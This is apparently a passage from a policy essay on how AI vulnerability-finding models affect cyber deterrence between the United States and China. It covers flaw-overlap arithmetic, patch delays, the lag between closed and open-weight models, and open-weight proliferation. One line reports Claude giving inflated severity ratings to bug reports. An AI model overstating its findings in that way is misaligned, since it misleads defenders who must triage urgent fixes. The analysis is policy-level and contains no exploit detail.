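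Nye replied, in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019), that a country doesn't have to choose between deterrence and persistent engagement. American officials had recently acknowledged an operation that stopped Russia from disrupting the 2018 congressional elections, and he thought such operations could reinforce deterrence if properly used. A paper from HCSS, a Dutch research centre, warns that persistent engagement could provoke new kinds of retaliation and speed up the spread of offensive tools. This warning is more relevant now because AI makes continuous operations cheaper.

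The United States and China could both do serious damage long before Mythos, and neither stopped spying on the other. CFR's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* argues that threats won't change Beijing's behaviour because China's hacking serves interests Beijing considers non-negotiable, such as technological self-sufficiency. Better models don't change that calculation much.

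If rivals each have such models, that may do more to prevent a very large attack. Nobody has yet shut down a large part of a rival's power grid for weeks. Fear of retaliation could be one reason, but such attacks are also difficult, and the economic damage would hurt both the United States and China. The two countries also wouldn't have the same amount to lose. Nye cites two American authors who thought the United States should hesitate to start a large cyber war because it depended so heavily on its networks.

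Language is another problem. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also covers threats meant to force a rival to do something, according to CFR's *Expansive and Dangerous Chinese View of Cyber Deterrence*. Zhou's example of nuclear war uses the narrower meaning, but an American official who knows the broader one might reasonably worry that a "strategic deterrent" is meant for more than preventing attacks.

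There is a better argument for Zhou's conclusion than the nuclear one. A state can also deter attacks by making them likely to fail, which Nye calls denial, and it can do this without knowing who the attacker is. According to Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), Zhou wants China to find and repair its own flaws before anyone else finds them. This is a sensible reason for China to want a strong model, even if the United States had no Mythos.

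### What happens when both sides use the same software?

American and Chinese organisations both use Windows and Linux, so fixing a flaw in one country can protect people in the other. It can also stop the other country's spies from using a flaw they were saving for later.

Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws. One state's model finds 60% of them, and the state has all 600 fixed. A rival state's model independently finds 40%, and its government keeps them secret. The first state's fixes eliminate 240 (60%) of the rival's 400 flaws and leave 160, even though the first state never learned which flaws its rival had found.

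The result depends on how much the two models' findings overlap and on what the first state does with its own.

| Situation | Flaws the second state can still use |
|---|---|
| The models search independently and the first state has all 600 fixed | 160 |
| All 400 are also among the first state's 600 | 0 |
| The models find completely different flaws | 400 |
| The first state keeps 60 for its own attacks and has 540 fixed | 184 |
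| The first state keeps all 600 | 400 |
| The first state reports all 600, but maintainers fix only 12% | About 371 |

If both states hoard every flaw they find, 760 flaws known to at least one government stay open. Both states know 240 of these, but neither can tell which ones. The first state has to assume a 40% chance that its rival knows any given flaw in its collection. If either state keeps a flaw for a future attack, it therefore leaves its own hospitals exposed to that flaw.

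People have found the same flaws less often than this example assumes. In a 2017 study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, RAND researchers estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris put the rate at 15% to 20% in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. They studied flaws in popular products such as Chrome and Android, where many people are searching, which would help explain their higher rate. The second state would lose about 23 of its 400 flaws in a year at RAND's rate, or 60 to 80 at Harvard's.

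Both studies date from when people did most of the searching, and there appears to be no equivalent measurement for AI models. Models may find the same flaws more often than people do, because they learn from similar code and find the easiest flaws first. On Amazon's tasks from June, for example, models from three companies found the same flaws as Fable. However, GPT-6 Cyber found serious Firefox flaws that earlier models had missed. The overlap is probably high for easy flaws and much lower for the difficult ones that a spy agency would most like to keep.

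The table's last row uses the share of Anthropic's open-source bug reports that maintainers had fixed by early November. It shows that the first state's better model hardly matters if nobody can fix the bugs.

The flaws 360 says it found in Windows raise the same issue. If the company tells Microsoft about them, American users become safer as well. Caijing reports that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of the first 3,432 flaws attributed to Tulongfeng, so officials knew about at least those. It doesn't say whether the software's makers did.

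Shared software makes the contest less like an arms race, but the United States and China may come to share less of it. 360 is offering its tools first to Chinese suppliers, including the makers of the Kylin operating system. Some fixes will still help both countries because Kylin is based on Linux. But a fix to code that only Chinese organisations run helps only China, and an American spy agency that finds a flaw in that code can keep it secret without putting American users at risk.

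### How long do defenders have?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. People with access to the best closed models can look for flaws and fix them before attackers get an equally good model without safeguards.

Suppose a developer takes 45 days to fix a flaw and its customers take another 120 to install the fix, 165 days in all. If the lag is seven months, or about 210 days, defenders finish with 45 days to spare, but if it is four months, or about 120 days, the slowest customers are exposed for 45 days. Both figures depend on defenders finding the flaw on the day the closed model comes out. If they find it two months later, the slowest customers are exposed for about 15 days even with the longer lag.

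Measured repair times vary a great deal. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the ones it told them about in 2021. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, for serious flaws attackers were known to be using, organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to install it on half of the affected systems. About 8% were still unpatched after a year.

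Adding these figures gives 107 days. With a lag of four months, half the systems would be safe with about two weeks to spare. The slowest 8% would need well over a year, longer than any recent estimate of the lag. The two studies covered different flaws, so this is only a rough calculation, but it shows that the average matters less than the slow organisations, because a ransomware gang can choose its victims from those that haven't updated.

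Open-source projects are often slower to produce the fix itself. On 2 November, 209 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most of the flaws it had reported were still unresolved, though many had been reported well after the announcement.

Counting from the lag alone is also seriously flawed, because attackers can work backwards from a published patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Zhou described a patch released in the morning and an attack beginning that evening. In the 45-and-120-day example, an attacker could start on day 45, using a model that is already public. Customers who wait the full 120 days would be exposed for almost all of that time, even if the lag were several years.

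The lag protects people from flaws that attackers haven't found yet. Once a fix is public, only installing it quickly protects them. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so Mozilla can protect its users within days. A hospital may have to wait until it can take a scanner out of service, and a better model won't shorten that wait.

Defenders also need to know which patches to install first. Many rely on the US National Vulnerability Database, where NIST staff add severity ratings and lists of affected products to newly reported flaws. In February 2024, two years before Mythos, NIST cut back sharply on this work. By May, VulnCheck found that more than 90% of the entries added since the cutback were still waiting for analysis.

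Poor AI reports made matters worse. The project behind curl, a data transfer program used in a huge number of products, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones. With better models, maintainers get fewer reports of imaginary flaws but many more of real ones, and someone still has to check each report. Inflated severity ratings like Claude's add to the problem, because a hospital with one technician can't tell which of fifty "critical" updates are really urgent.

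### Who gains when everyone can download a model?

Nye noted that only nine states have nuclear weapons, while any number of states and criminals can write or buy malicious code. Open-weight models make that even easier. Nye argued that whether deterrence works depends on "who and what", and that it works worst against people with little to lose. He quoted Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who worried less about China than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose". Ransomware gangs are also hard to deter because they have no infrastructure, such as a power grid, that a state could threaten.

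The best argument for letting these models spread is that defenders need them more. A bank in Kenya that never got into Glasswing can run GLM-5.3 on its own code, and Washington can't cut it off. Strong attackers will get such tools in any case. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, said of 360 in The News International's *New AI weapon?* that "these things are going to come out anyway". One good fix to a shared program can also protect millions of users, whereas an attacker has to break into each target separately.

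Until the summer, the test results favoured defenders too, because open-weight models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Finding a flaw is often enough for a defender to start repairing it, but an attacker needs a working exploit. GLM-5.3's progress at building exploits has weakened this argument.

However, an attacker benefits from a model immediately, while a defender still has to fix the flaws the model finds. The attacker also needs only one route in. If a gang and a small hospital both download GLM-5.3 on the same day, the gang can start attacking that night, but the hospital may need months to fix its systems and a budget it doesn't have. Governments can also attack with models they call defensive. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that both Washington and Beijing present these systems as defensive, yet argues that the race between them favours offence.

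Rebecca Slayton's research helps explain why both cases can be partly right. In a 2017 article, reviewed alongside Nye's in Valeriano's *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), she argued that there is no general balance between attack and defence, because it depends on each side's skills, organisation and potential gains. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. By that reasoning, an organisation like Mozilla, which can repair its code quickly, gains from the spread of strong models, while the small hospital probably loses, at least until someone else maintains its systems.

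Among states, the same reasoning favours those that can organise repairs across hospitals, utilities and local government. A weaker state with few networks of its own and a grudge against a richer one may gain more from attacking. For example, Nye blames North Korea for the 2014 attack that damaged machines and data at Sony Pictures, apparently in retaliation for a film it disliked.

Zhou is suspicious of American calls for regulation. In the October interview, he compared them to nuclear powers' demands for non-proliferation once they have their own weapons. The leading companies do have an interest in rules that slow their rivals. But Chinese hospitals are as vulnerable to ransomware as American ones, and Beijing proposed export controls of its own two days after the interview.
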